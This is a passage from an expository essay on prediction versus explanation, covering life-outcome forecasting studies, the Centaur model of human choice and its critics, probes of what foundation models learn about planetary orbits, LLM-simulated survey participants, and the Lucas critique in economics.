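In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families to look for the missing information. They deliberately included many children whose GPA was far above or below the forecast of the Challenge's best model. They group bias and estimation variance as learning error. The rest of the prediction error is irreducible noise, which here means variation among children with the same recorded characteristics.

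Some of that variation came from events after age nine. One boy, Charles, had a predicted GPA of 3.15 but reported 1.75 for a term in which he attended online school from the basement and often played video games. Other causes were present earlier, but nobody had recorded them. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning, and her GPA was 3.75 rather than the predicted 3.04. The survey had measured still other causes too crudely. Hennessey had chosen "not very close", the lowest option, to describe her relationship with her mother, but in the interview she described physical fights and said her mother sometimes threw her out of the house. Her GPA was 1.25, compared with a prediction of 2.71.

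These stories suggest causes but don't establish them. Other children may have had a helpful neighbour or a violent home without getting unusual grades. Lundberg and colleagues guarded against some bias by also interviewing families whose children's grades were predicted well, and by not telling the main interviewer a child's actual or predicted grades. But interviews after the fact cannot show what a child's GPA would have been if events had gone differently.

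Recording more details about each child could also increase learning error. Even if a researcher cut the variables to 1,000 and allowed only for straight-line effects and interactions between pairs, the model would have 500,500 coefficients to estimate from the outcomes of about 2,000 children in the Challenge's training data. Collecting data on more families would reduce learning error, but it wouldn't supply the information the survey had left out.

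### More outcomes, more people and newer models

The Challenge covered only six outcomes, and others might have been easier to predict. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, therefore tested 484 outcomes from the same study, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the procedure they used to choose a model did no better than guessing the average. The procedure's median gain in R² over a regression on a single, automatically selected variable was 0.01.

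A few outcomes were much more predictable, including household income, with an R² of 0.53, and the teenager's height, with an R² of 0.62. For height, a simple regression using only the best single variable, the child's sex, had an R² of 0.33. When the researchers added the child's height percentile at age nine, the regression matched the complex procedure's 0.62. This suggests the complex procedure had mostly learned to predict teenage height from childhood height.

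Others hoped that population records and newer neural networks would do better. Savcisens and colleagues trained one such network, life2vec, on Danish records. It treats a life as a sequence of events, much as a language model treats a sentence as a sequence of words, and they reported that it forecast early death better than existing methods. PreFer, a contest in the Netherlands, included a version of life2vec. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest, in which 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child in the following three years. Some used a survey with known outcomes for 987 people in the training data, and others used official registers covering about 4 million people. The scores below are F1 scores.

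| Forecast | Survey | Registers |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on age, gender, education, partner and existing children | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Regression on stated intention to have children | 0.64 | no data |
| life2vec | not entered | 0.57 |
| Best model | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.86–0.94 | 0.88–0.96 |

The best model in both parts of the contest was a set of boosted decision trees. A language model fitted to written descriptions of people's lives scored 0.57, the same as life2vec. The two columns are not directly comparable, because 22% of people in the survey had a child, compared with 15% in the registers, and F1 tends to be higher when an outcome is more common. After Sivak and colleagues matched the rates, the best survey model's score fell to 0.63, which was still no worse than the score of the register model trained on thousands of times as many people.

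Most of the survey's advantage came from asking people whether they intended to have children. Intentions probably cause births, but they also mediate the effects of other causes. A model that relies on them can forecast well without showing how housing, money or a partner's wishes led people to want a child.

The ceiling comes from a simulation in which only age, partnership, intentions and chance affect births. Chance affects when people conceive, whether pregnancies are lost and whether contraception fails. The lower figures are based on the assumption that contraceptive failure accounts for 17% of births, and the higher ones on the assumption that it accounts for 1%. The simulated people never change their minds or lose a partner, so the true ceiling is probably lower, though better medical data might make some of these chance events predictable. The best models still fell well short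 of the ceiling, so chance in reproduction alone doesn't account for their errors.

Different kinds of data may still improve predictions. *Large language models predict cognition and education* (2025) reports successfully predicting school-related outcomes from essays by people born in Britain in 1958, but adds that prediction alone doesn't explain why the essays are informative.

### Small effects and explained variance

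A low score does not show that the variables in a model have no effect. Suppose that a programme reaches a random half of pupils and raises their test scores by 0.2 standard deviations. Because of the programme, half of the pupils score 0.1 standard deviations above the overall average and half score 0.1 below it, other things being equal. The programme therefore explains 0.1², or about 1%, of the variance. More generally, if a treatment reaches a random share p of people and raises the outcome by d standard deviations, the share of variance it explains is approximately

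R² = p(1 − p)d²

If a programme raised pupils' test scores by an average of 0.2 standard deviations, knowing who took part would be almost useless for predicting individual scores. A randomly chosen participant would outscore a randomly chosen non-participant only 56% of the time. But in a trial with 10,000 pupils, the estimated effect would have a standard error of about 0.02, a tenth of the effect itself. As Lundberg and colleagues note, researchers can estimate group averages well even when individuals within each group vary greatly.

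In the formula, explained variance also depends on the share of people who receive a treatment. If the programme reached only 1% of pupils, it would explain 0.04% of the variance. If it reached everyone, it would explain none, because pupils would no longer differ in whether they took part. Its effect on each pupil would be the same in all three cases.

Low accuracy is better evidence against a claim that a few measured causes account for most of the differences between people. For example, the Challenge's R² of 0.2 would seriously weaken the claim that circumstances by age nine largely determine a teenager's grades. That claim could still be true only if the survey had missed or badly measured the important circumstances, or if the teams had data on too few families to learn how those circumstances combine.

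### How much of the predictable part a theory captures

Since some outcomes are less predictable than others, Hofman and colleagues recommend comparing a theory's accuracy with the best that anyone could achieve. Fudenberg, Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan (2022) turn this idea into a measure in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*. A theory's completeness is its share of the achievable reduction in error:

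completeness = (baseline error − theory's error) / (baseline error − best achievable error)

If a simple baseline has an error of 10, the theory has an error of 6, and the best possible predictor has an error of 5, the theory's completeness is (10 − 6) / (10 − 5) = 80%. The theory removes only 40% of the baseline error, but no predictor using the same information could remove more than 50%.

In laboratory experiments, many people answer the same question, so researchers can estimate the lowest achievable error by using the average answer as the forecast for each question. Fudenberg and colleagues found that prospect theory, a model of how people value gambles, captured about 95% of the predictable variation in one such set of answers. Theories of how people try to imitate random coin flips captured only a small part of the predictable variation.

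Surveys of people's lives rarely contain enough people with identical characteristics for this method, so researchers have to use the best model they have found as a stand-in. In the example above, if someone found a predictor with an error of 4, the theory's completeness would drop from 80% to 67%, even though the theory had not changed.

Completeness also measures how well a model predicts, not how well it identifies causes. If Cantrell and colleagues' complex procedure gives the best possible forecast of teenagers' height, a regression on sex alone is about 53% complete. Adding height at age nine raises this to nearly 100% but doesn't explain why some nine-year-olds were taller than others.

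A theory can also score well because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything. A theory with a separate adjustable number for every question would be 100% complete given enough data, but it would rule nothing out. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020) test for this in *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?* by fitting theories to artificial data as well as real data. A theory that fits real choices closely and artificial ones badly captures something specific about how people behave. They found that some economic models with only a few adjustable numbers also fit a wide range of artificial patterns, which makes the models' success with real data less impressive.

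## Neural networks that predict human behaviour

A model with enough adjustable numbers can fit almost any pattern, and large neural networks have billions of them. One such network, Centaur, predicts people's choices in psychological experiments more accurately than the theories psychologists designed for those experiments. Its critics mostly accept this but deny that Centaur helps explain how people choose.

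### Training on ten million choices

*Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) started from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Given a text, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. The team rewrote 160 psychological experiments as text, including the instructions, what participants saw, what they chose and what they won. The resulting dataset, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in tasks ranging from slot-machine games to memory tests.

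The team then fine-tuned Llama, that is, trained it further on the new data. They left the original parameters unchanged and added 0.15% as many new ones. Only the participants' choices counted towards the training error, so the network learned to predict what people did rather than the wording of the experimenters' instructions.

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, object that the network has about 7,000 parameters for every choice in the data. Since most of those stayed fixed, the relevant figure is closer to ten. Even ten might be enough to memorise much of the sample, so Centaur's accuracy has to be judged on people it was not trained on. Binz and colleagues trained it on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. Their score was the average negative log-likelihood,

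NLL = −(1/T) Σ log pₜ

where T is the number of choices and pₜ is the probability that the model gave to the choice the participant actually made. Lower is better, and guessing at random between two options scores 0.69.

Centaur's rivals were specialised cognitive models, which are far smaller. The Rescorla–Wagner model of a game with two slot machines, for example, keeps a value V for each machine and updates it after each play:

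V ← V + α(r − V)

Here r is the reward and α is how fast the player learns. The model chooses the first machine with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β(V₁ − V₂))), where β is how strongly the values guide the choice. If V₁ is 0.8, V₂ is 0.2 and β is 2.5, the probability is 82%. Each number in the model stands for a claim about how people learn or choose, whereas no single parameter of Centaur does.

Centaur's average score was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for the cognitive models (lower is better). This means that Centaur typically assigned a probability of 64% to what the person did, while the cognitive models assigned 57%. Centaur did better in all but one of the experiments compared.

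*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that this comparison puts the cognitive models at a disadvantage. Psychologists usually fit these models to each person separately, but here the models had to predict people they had not been fitted to. Centaur also had to predict new people, but it may have been able to pick up each person's habits from the earlier choices in the text. A cognitive model with one fixed learning rate for everyone cannot adjust in that way.

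Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in Psych-101. One used the two-step task, in which a first choice usually leads to a particular second choice. Psych-101 includes this task with a story about spaceships, but the new data came from a study by Feher da Silva and Hare, who introduced a story about magic carpets.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
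| Two-step task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

These tests are better than ones that change only the participants, but the second is easier than it looks. This is because Psych-101 already included games with two machines and with more than three, and because the cognitive model barely improved on random guessing, which scores 1.10 with three options.

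### Predicting a choice and generating behaviour

All these scores come from predicting one choice at a time, with the participant's real earlier choices included in the input. A model can do this well and still behave unlike a person when it makes the choices itself. For example, in a 100-round game with two slot machines, the first machine pays out more often until round 50 and the second does so afterwards. A player stays with the first machine until noticing the change, then switches for good in round 56. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will correctly predict 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But if the model plays the game itself, starting with the first machine, it will never switch.

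Namazova and colleagues had Centaur play a game of this kind 32 times, adding its own choices to the text as it went. In some runs it never left the first machine, and in others it seemed to choose at random. Llama without the extra training predicted less accurately but switched machines more convincingly. However, the study compared these runs with artificial data from a Rescorla–Wagner model, so this result alone doesn't show that Centaur differs from people.

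Their second test used human data from the horizon task, which was designed to measure how exploration changes with the number of choices left. People explore the less familiar machine more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Centaur predicted their choices about as well as the cognitive model did, but it did not show this effect when it played the task itself. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur earned about as much as people in the same task and explored to a similar degree. Both findings could be right, because a network can explore as much as people do on average without adjusting to the number of choices left.

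The third test was a card-sorting task from outside Psych-101, in which players must work out an unstated rule and notice when it changes. Centaur predicted people's behaviour less accurately than the specialised model did. When it played the task itself, it made far more errors than people did.

Namazova and colleagues don't think a simulator has to explain anything. AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, is useful to biologists even though it does not model how proteins fold. Namazova and colleagues instead criticise Centaur because it doesn't yet generate behaviour reliably enough to stand in for participants when psychologists plan an experiment.

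### Changing the instructions

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the text that Centaur receives. They used the four tasks in which it had predicted people best and compared its scores with those of the specialised models:

| Text given to Centaur | Tasks in which it still beat the cognitive models |
|---|---|
| Everything except the instructions | 4 of 4 |
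| An order to always answer J, in place of the instructions | 4 of 4 |
| Only the sequence of choices | 2 of 4 |

Centaur's accuracy fell in every case, so the missing text mattered. But Liu and Ding conclude that the network relies largely on superficial statistical cues, such as whether a person tends to repeat or alternate choices. The last row is good evidence for this, because a list of choices alone contains no information about the task.

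The order to answer J is harder to interpret. Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to predict participants rather than to follow instructions, and the participants never received this order, so Centaur could predict their choices better by ignoring it. But almost anyone told to press J would do so, and a psychologist who wants to know how people would act under new instructions needs a model that responds to those instructions.

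Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, object that Centaur produces "wildly implausible behaviour" after simple changes to an experiment because it lacks the most basic limits of human cognition. Critics told Science (2025) that it could recall far more digits than people can and respond faster than any human. Binz and colleagues had found that Centaur's uncertainty about a choice predicted how long people took to make it better than the cognitive models did, with an R² of 0.58 compared with 0.38. These findings are compatible because a network can rank choices by difficulty without having any human limit on speed or memory.

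Bowers and colleagues also say that nobody had put Centaur through severe tests, meaning ones it would probably fail if it did not work as people do. A high average score over millions of choices is not a severe test, because most of those choices may be easy to predict from habit. The reversals and horizon effects are better candidates, since psychologists designed the tasks that measure them to reveal how people learn and explore.

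### Behaviour without cognition

Orr and colleagues think that even perfect predictions would not make Centaur a theory of the mind, because it does not specify a mechanism. No serious theory of memory allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes, or long lists to be easier to remember than short ones. But the same kind of network would probably reproduce those patterns if someone trained it on invented data that contained them.

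Binz and colleagues had tried to show that Centaur is specific to people. In one experiment, participants had to predict the moves of either a person or an artificial agent in economic games. In the participants' place, Centaur correctly predicted 64% of the human moves but only 35% of the artificial ones, a pattern similar to that of the original participants. This is evidence about the trained network, but Orr and colleagues object to the method, which would have worked just as well on a species with a different kind of memory.

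Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023), replying to a critique of neural networks as models of vision, defend the networks' flexibility because it gives psychologists one framework for many phenomena. This is an advantage for research, but the flexibility also makes a good fit less informative about which mechanism people use.

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) found that other language models fit human behaviour in the two-step task almost as well as Centaur when given information about the task's structure but no training on it. In some cases the difference was not statistically significant. Networks without Centaur's special training could also match brain scans well, which weakens another argument that Centaur resembles people. These results are another case of the Rashomon effect. Da Pelo and colleagues call it the "ascription fallacy" to infer human-like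 processes from human-like output.

Orr and colleagues note that the team behind Centaur first presented the network as a unified model of cognition, then toned down this claim for the published version, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). Binz said at the time that Centaur "needs to be externally validated by the research community", as Whalen reports in *Groundbreaking new AI trained on psychology studies can predict human behavior*. A bolder press release on the German science news service idw credited Centaur with both transparent explanation and reliable prediction, but the tests support only the prediction. Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to improve a readable theory of one task, though the explanation there comes from the theory.

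### Testing what a network has learned about orbits

Nobody knows the full mechanism behind human choices, so nobody can check directly whether Centaur has found it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, avoided this problem by studying planets. Kepler could predict where planets would be by treating their orbits as ellipses. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force

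F = Gm₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. His law also applied to problems that had nothing to do with orbits.

The team used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems and trained a network to predict each planet's next position. On new solar systems its R² was above 0.9999. They then tested whether it had learned Newton's mechanics, using a method they call an inductive bias probe:

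1. They defined the state that matters in Newton's theory, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. They made 100 small datasets in which the output was a simple function of that state.
3. They fine-tuned the network on each dataset and recorded its predictions for new cases.
4. They checked whether orbits in similar states received similar predictions, and compared the result with a model that had been given the state directly.

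The probe uses small datasets because many rules fit them, so the network's predictions for new cases depend on its inductive bias, its tendency to generalise in some ways rather than others. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should base those predictions on the orbit's state. This network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

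Its predictions of force were also poor. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on true forces and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. They found a different formula in each of five samples of solar systems, and some formulas did not include distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from the model that had access to the state.

The board game Othello gave a similar result. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, and a network that had learned the game should treat them alike. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a network of the same type scored 0.70 after training on millions of games and 0.71 without training. Yet about 90% of the moves the trained network ranked first were legal. Vafa and colleagues suggest that such networks group boards by which moves are legal next. This grouping is enough to predict a legal move but leaves out much of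 the board.

### A design that recovers the force

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) showed that the problem was partly due to the network's design. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and initially treated neighbouring bins as unrelated symbols. Liu and colleagues gave their network the coordinates themselves, and added noise to past positions during training so that it would learn to correct small errors. They then varied how many past positions it could use.

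With 100 past positions, they could read the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly from the network's internal values, with an R² of 0.998, but the force less exactly, at about 0.9. With two positions the pattern reversed, and the R² for the force rose to 0.999. The equation of motion helps to explain why. For a short time step h,

x(t + h) ≈ 2x(t) − x(t − h) + h²a(t)

where x is the planet's position and a is its acceleration, which gravity determines. The first two terms continue the planet's path in a straight line. A network that has only two positions must work out something like the acceleration to do better than that line, whereas a network with 100 positions can fit an ellipse.

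Yet the network given 100 positions predicted better than the one given two, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A researcher choosing by accuracy would have picked the network that fits Kepler's ellipses over the one that encodes Newton's force. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's equation needs only two. Their evidence for the force also comes from regressions on the network's internal values, which show that the network encodes the force but not that it would use this information in a new task. Vafa and colleagues' probe tests for that use.

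The difference would matter if something knocked a planet off course. At first, most of its last 100 positions would lie on the old orbit, so an ellipse fitted to them would give bad forecasts for some time. A network that computed the force would need only two positions after the knock. Liu and colleagues expect this kind of advantage but present it as speculation.

### From planets to people

Psychologists could apply the probe to any theory precise enough to define a state. For example, they could fine-tune Centaur on small datasets generated from the values in the Rescorla–Wagner model and test whether it generalises according to those values. If it did not, they would learn that the network does not organise choices by those values, but people still might. Vafa and colleagues could treat such a failure as an error in the network only because they had generated the data with Newton's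 laws.

Liu and colleagues' solution is harder to apply to human behaviour. Two positions are enough for a model of a planet's orbit, but an employee's reaction to a pay offer may depend on a promise made years ago, and nobody can say in advance how much history to include. The simulated orbits also had almost no noise, and the positions contained nearly all the information needed to predict the next one. If near-perfect accuracy was poor evidence of the right mechanism under those conditions, moderate accuracy on survey data that omit many causes is even weaker evidence.

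### Simulated participants and populations

Some researchers use general language models to forecast the results of social experiments without training them for a specific task. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Luke Hewitt and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 simulate the responses of representative samples of Americans in 70 survey experiments. The simulated effects correlated with the 476 measured effects at 0.85, and at 0.90 for unpublished experiments that could not have been in the training data.

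This is more useful for policy than most forecasts because the model predicted causal effects, meaning what happens when an experimenter changes something. It could do so without revealing why the change works. But a correlation doesn't show whether the predicted effects are the right size. If every simulated effect were twice the size of the real one, the correlation would still be 1, and a government relying on the simulation would expect twice the benefit it got.

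Other researchers simulate particular people. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, gave a language model transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans and had it answer a social survey as each of them. The model matched the participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

Newer language models are not necessarily better at imitating people. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* describes a study based on Psych-201, a successor to Psych-101 that contains about 26 million responses from about 208,000 participants. In the study, the training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant made it worse at imitating people, and the effect grew with each generation of models. A simulated participant should make the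 human mistakes that a helpful assistant should avoid.

Simulations of whole populations need further evidence, because the outcome depends on how people interact. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2025 review in which 22 of 35 such papers relied mainly on believability, which usually means that human judges or other language models found the output realistic. They propose grading simulations by how much their authors commit to and support:

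| Level | What the researchers provide | Example: a simulated social network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A simulation | Language models post and reply freely |
| 1 | A measurable pattern that it reproduces | Opinions become polarised |
| 2 | A hypothesis about which parts correspond to real causes | Feeds that promote popular posts drive polarisation |
| 3 | Evidence that could count against the hypothesis | Weakening this promotion reduces polarisation, as in earlier research |

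At level 1, the simulation may forecast polarisation on similar networks. The researchers need at least level 2 to have a basis for saying what would happen if a company changed its feed. Zhao and colleagues also warn against using evidence about individual agents to support claims about the whole system. On that view, the match with survey answers would support claims about the simulated individuals, but not about how their opinions would spread.

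The scale helps expose claims that have no stated mechanism, but it is less helpful for comparing mechanisms, because any relevant evidence is enough to reach level 3. Zhao and colleagues let each field decide how much evidence is enough.

### Opacity and the link to the world

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that the main obstacle to explaining things with neural networks is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is about. Many people instead blame the difficulty of following the networks' calculations. Sullivan compares two opaque networks that classify images. One recognises skin cancer, and it can add to doctors' understanding because they already have good evidence that the look of a mole is connected with the disease. The other guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs of their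 faces. Its accuracy explains little without independent evidence about whether it depends on biology or, say, on grooming.

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart reply in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* that this works only for a weak kind of understanding. They argue that to explain a phenomenon with a network, a researcher has to understand how the network gets from inputs to outputs, and that opacity prevents this.

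The research on orbits partly supports each side. Vafa and colleagues found, without looking inside their network, that it had not learned Newton's mechanics, so researchers can test the link between an opaque model and a theory they already have. But someone who didn't know Newton's law could not have used the probe to discover it, and would have had to extract a formula from the network in some other way. Räz and Beisbart therefore seem right about new explanations. Sullivan is right that transparency would not be enough, because psychologists who could follow every calculation in Centaur would still need evidence that people choose in the same way.

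## When policies or conditions change

Even if psychologists showed that a network chooses the way people do, people may choose differently once their circumstances change. A distribution shift is a difference between the data researchers used to fit a model and the data they later apply it to. Some relations hold after such a shift and others do not, and the model's earlier accuracy does not show which will hold.

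### Relations that survive a change elsewhere

In 1944 the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo used a car to illustrate how an accurate relation can fail when conditions change. On a flat, dry road, a driver can measure precisely how the car's top speed depends on the position of the accelerator pedal. That relation is enough for driving at a chosen speed, but it would fail if any working part of the engine changed. The laws of friction and thermodynamics would still hold. Haavelmo called a relation autonomous to the extent that it would keep holding despite changes elsewhere in the system.

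Suppose that in a wheat market q is the quantity sold, p the price and r the rainfall relative to an average year:

Demand: q = 10 − p

Supply: q = p + 2r

Setting supply equal to demand gives p = 5 − r, so a trader can forecast the price from the rainfall without knowing anything about demand or supply. Then the government taxes sellers 2 per unit. Sellers now receive p − 2, so supply becomes q = p − 2 + 2r and the price becomes 6 − r. The trader's forecasts are now always 1 too low. The demand equation still holds, because the tax does not change how buyers respond to the price they pay.

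The demand and supply equations form a structural model, because each is meant to hold even if the other changes. The trader has a reduced-form model, which describes how observed variables move together but not the decisions behind them. Haavelmo pointed out that a relation derived by combining others can never be more autonomous than the relations it came from. He also thought that no mathematical test could show which equations are more basic, so economists have to know something about how the market works.

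Haavelmo also explained why forecasters tend to use relations that fail when conditions change. A factor that could strongly affect an outcome can have no influence in a particular dataset because it did not vary there. The tax in the wheat market had always been zero, so a forecaster who left it out lost no accuracy until the government introduced it.

Jacob Marschak, another economist, argued in 1953, however, that many policy questions require only part of a structural model. If the government had often changed the wheat tax in the past, for reasons unrelated to the market, a regression of price on tax would show how much a further change would raise the price. Predicting the effects of a first tax requires more knowledge of the structure, but still not all of it. Suppose that both sides of the market are twice as sensitive to price, with demand q = 15 − 2p and supply q = 2p − 5 + 4r.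 The price is still 5 − r without the tax and 6 − r with it, but in a year of average rainfall the tax now cuts sales from 5 to 3 instead of from 5 to 4. A minister therefore needs only the ratio of the two slopes to predict how much of the tax buyers will pay, but needs the slopes themselves to predict how much money it will raise.

### The Lucas critique

The wheat tax did not change buyers' behaviour, but Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that economic policies usually do, because people base their decisions on expectations that depend on policy. At the time, economists were using large statistical models to argue that a government could permanently reduce unemployment by accepting higher inflation.

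Suppose that the output gap, the percentage by which a country's output exceeds its normal level, follows this rule:

output gap = 2 × (inflation − expected inflation)

For many years inflation has varied unpredictably around an average of 2%, and people have expected 2%. An economist who regresses the output gap on inflation finds

output gap = 2 × inflation − 4

The slope is 2 and the forecasts are excellent, in holdout data as well. The government concludes that raising average inflation to 5% will raise output by 2 × 5 − 4 = 6 points. If people's expectations close half of the distance to actual inflation each year, this happens instead:

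| Year of the new policy | Inflation | Expected inflation | Forecast output gap | Actual output gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2% | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 5% | 3.5% | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 5% | 4.25% | 6 | 1.5 |

Once people expect 5%, the average gain is zero. If the government had announced the policy and people had believed it, there might have been no gain. Going back to 2% while people still expected 5% would push output 6 points below normal.

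A regression on data from the new period would give an output gap of 2 × inflation − 10. The slope is unchanged, so the apparent trade-off between inflation and output still appears in the data, even though no government can exploit it for long. A forecaster only has to correct the intercept to make excellent forecasts again. Lucas observed that professional forecasters did this routinely, and he praised the results. But he concluded that the features that make short-term forecasts succeed are "unrelated to quantitative policy evaluation".

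The slope can change too. In Lucas's model, producers see the price of their own product before they learn what has happened to prices in general. They want to produce more only if their own price has risen relative to others, so they have to guess how much of any unexpected rise is relative. The slope is βθ, where β is how strongly producers respond to a relative price change and

θ = τ² / (σ² + τ²)

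Here τ² is the variance of relative prices and σ² is the variance of the general price level around its expected value. If β is 4 and the two variances are equal, the slope is 2. If erratic policy triples σ², producers attribute more of each price rise to general inflation, and the slope falls to 1. Lucas had tested this prediction in 1973 with data from 18 countries. Extra spending raised output in countries where total spending was fairly stable, such as the United States, but mostly raised prices in Argentina, where total spending was volatile.

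Ignoring expectations can also make a policy's effect look too small. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how tax changes affect business investment, treating every change as permanent. Lucas considered an investment tax credit that is typically unavailable for five years and then available for one. Firms would hurry to invest before the credit ended, so by his rough calculation, switching it on would have about 4.5 times the effect that Hall and Jorgenson's method implied.

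Some economists hoped that behaviour would change slowly enough for equations estimated under the old policy to work for a few more quarters. Lucas replied that some changes are immediate. If a government announces a temporary income tax surcharge, households will cut their spending by less than their income falls, so they will spend a larger share of their disposable income right away. He proposed estimating how behaviour varies with the policy rule, so that economists could predict the effects of rules that people understand.

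Many later economists tried to answer the critique with models based on "deep parameters", such as people's tastes and available technology, which policy supposedly cannot change. *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015), a post on the economics blog Uneasy Money, calls it "mind-boggling" that anyone considers these models immune. Simulations support some of this scepticism. Chang, Kim and Schorfheide (2013) simulated an economy of diverse workers and fitted a standard model that treats all households as one. The model's supposedly fixed parameters shifted when the simulated tax policy changed. Haavelmo had warned that autonomy is always relative, since any relation may depend on a more basic system.

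### Sims's alternative and the evidence

Christopher Sims doubted that the structural models of the time contained much reliable structure. In 1980 he objected that economists identified their equations with "incredible" restrictions, for example by assuming that a variable affected demand but not supply when it could easily affect both. He proposed vector autoregressions (VARs), which forecast every variable from the recent past of all of them:

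yₜ = c + A₁yₜ₋₁ + … + A₄yₜ₋₄ + uₜ

Here yₜ is a list of variables in quarter t, c is a list of constants, each A is a table of coefficients, and uₜ is the part of yₜ that past values do not predict. Sims used six variables, including money, output, unemployment and wages. With four past quarters of each, the system has 150 coefficients, so estimation variance is a serious problem. Robert Litterman reduced this variance by shrinking the coefficients towards those of a random walk, and his forecasts in the early 1980s were about as accurate as those of leading commercial forecasters.

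Sims also replied to Lucas that real changes of regime are rare, and that most policy decisions are moves within a regime people already understand. When a central bank raises interest rates by a quarter of a point, as it has often done before, people have little reason to change how they form expectations. A model fitted to past data may then be a reasonable guide to the effects. This argument works well for ordinary decisions, but it doesn't help a government that plans to raise average inflation from 2% to 5%. Even for ordinary decisions, a VAR needs causal assumptions. If interest rates and output are both higher than forecast in the same quarter, the VAR does not show which one moved the other.

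Economists still dispute how much the Lucas critique matters in practice. Neil Ericsson and John Irons searched the literature citing Lucas and reported in 1995 that they had found virtually no empirical evidence for it. Jesper Lindé replied in 2001 that the usual test was too weak, because it often failed to detect the critique in realistically sized samples from simulated economies where the critique mattered. Glenn Rudebusch found in 2005 that plausible changes in US monetary policy would shift the coefficients of a typical VAR so little that researchers would struggle to notice. These findings are compatible, because the critique can be correct in principle and still make little difference under the policies that central banks have usually adopted.

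Comparisons of forecasts don't clearly favour either kind of model. Frank Smets and Raf Wouters reported in 2007 that their structural model of the US economy forecast better than VARs, especially two or three years ahead. Rochelle Edge and Refet Gürkaynak later compared a similar model with a VAR and with Federal Reserve staff forecasts. The structural model did about as well as the others, but in the calm years before the 2008 crisis all three forecast inflation and growth very poorly. Edge and Gürkaynak suggested that little was predictable in those years, in which case the forecasts were a poor test of the model's structure.

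A better test is to predict the effects of a policy that was not in the data. Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin (2006) did this for a Mexican programme that paid poor rural families to keep their children in school. They fitted a structural model to families who were not receiving the money. Children who go to school give up wages, so the model could treat the payment as a reduction in that loss. Its predictions came reasonably close to the effects on attendance in the government's randomised trial. Todd and Wolpin could not have used a reduced-form regression of attendance on payments, because nobody in their data had received any.

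### Friedman's case for judging theories by their predictions

In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, first published in 1953, Milton Friedman (1966) argued that the only relevant test of a theory is to compare its predictions with experience. Critics had complained that economists assumed perfect competition, or assumed that firms calculate the cost and revenue of each extra unit they produce. Friedman thought such complaints were irrelevant unless the critics could offer a theory that predicted better.

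Friedman's main argument was that every theory leaves things out. A fully realistic theory of the wheat market would have to include the colour of each trader's eyes. Everyone agrees that a theory can ignore eye colour but not costs, and he thought the only way to know this was to see which of them improves the predictions. He also dismissed asking business owners how they make decisions, comparing it to testing theories of longevity by asking people in their eighties why they have lived so long.

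Paul Samuelson objected in 1963 that a theory implies its own assumptions, so a false assumption is already a failed prediction. This is logically fair, but it doesn't explain which false assumptions are harmful. In 1992 the philosopher Daniel Hausman made a more practical objection with the example of buying a second-hand car. A test drive is enough for a buyer who only wants to repeat that drive, but one who wants to know how the car will perform on other roads, or after a part wears out, has good reason to look under the bonnet.

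The inflation example supports Hausman. While average inflation stayed at 2%, the theory that output depends on inflation and the theory that output depends on unexpected inflation made identical predictions. Friedman accepted that many hypotheses always fit the evidence and recommended choosing among them partly by simplicity, but here the simpler theory is wrong. Evidence about an assumption, such as whether firms expand when they expect all prices to rise together, could have helped economists choose between the two theories before anyone tried the policy.

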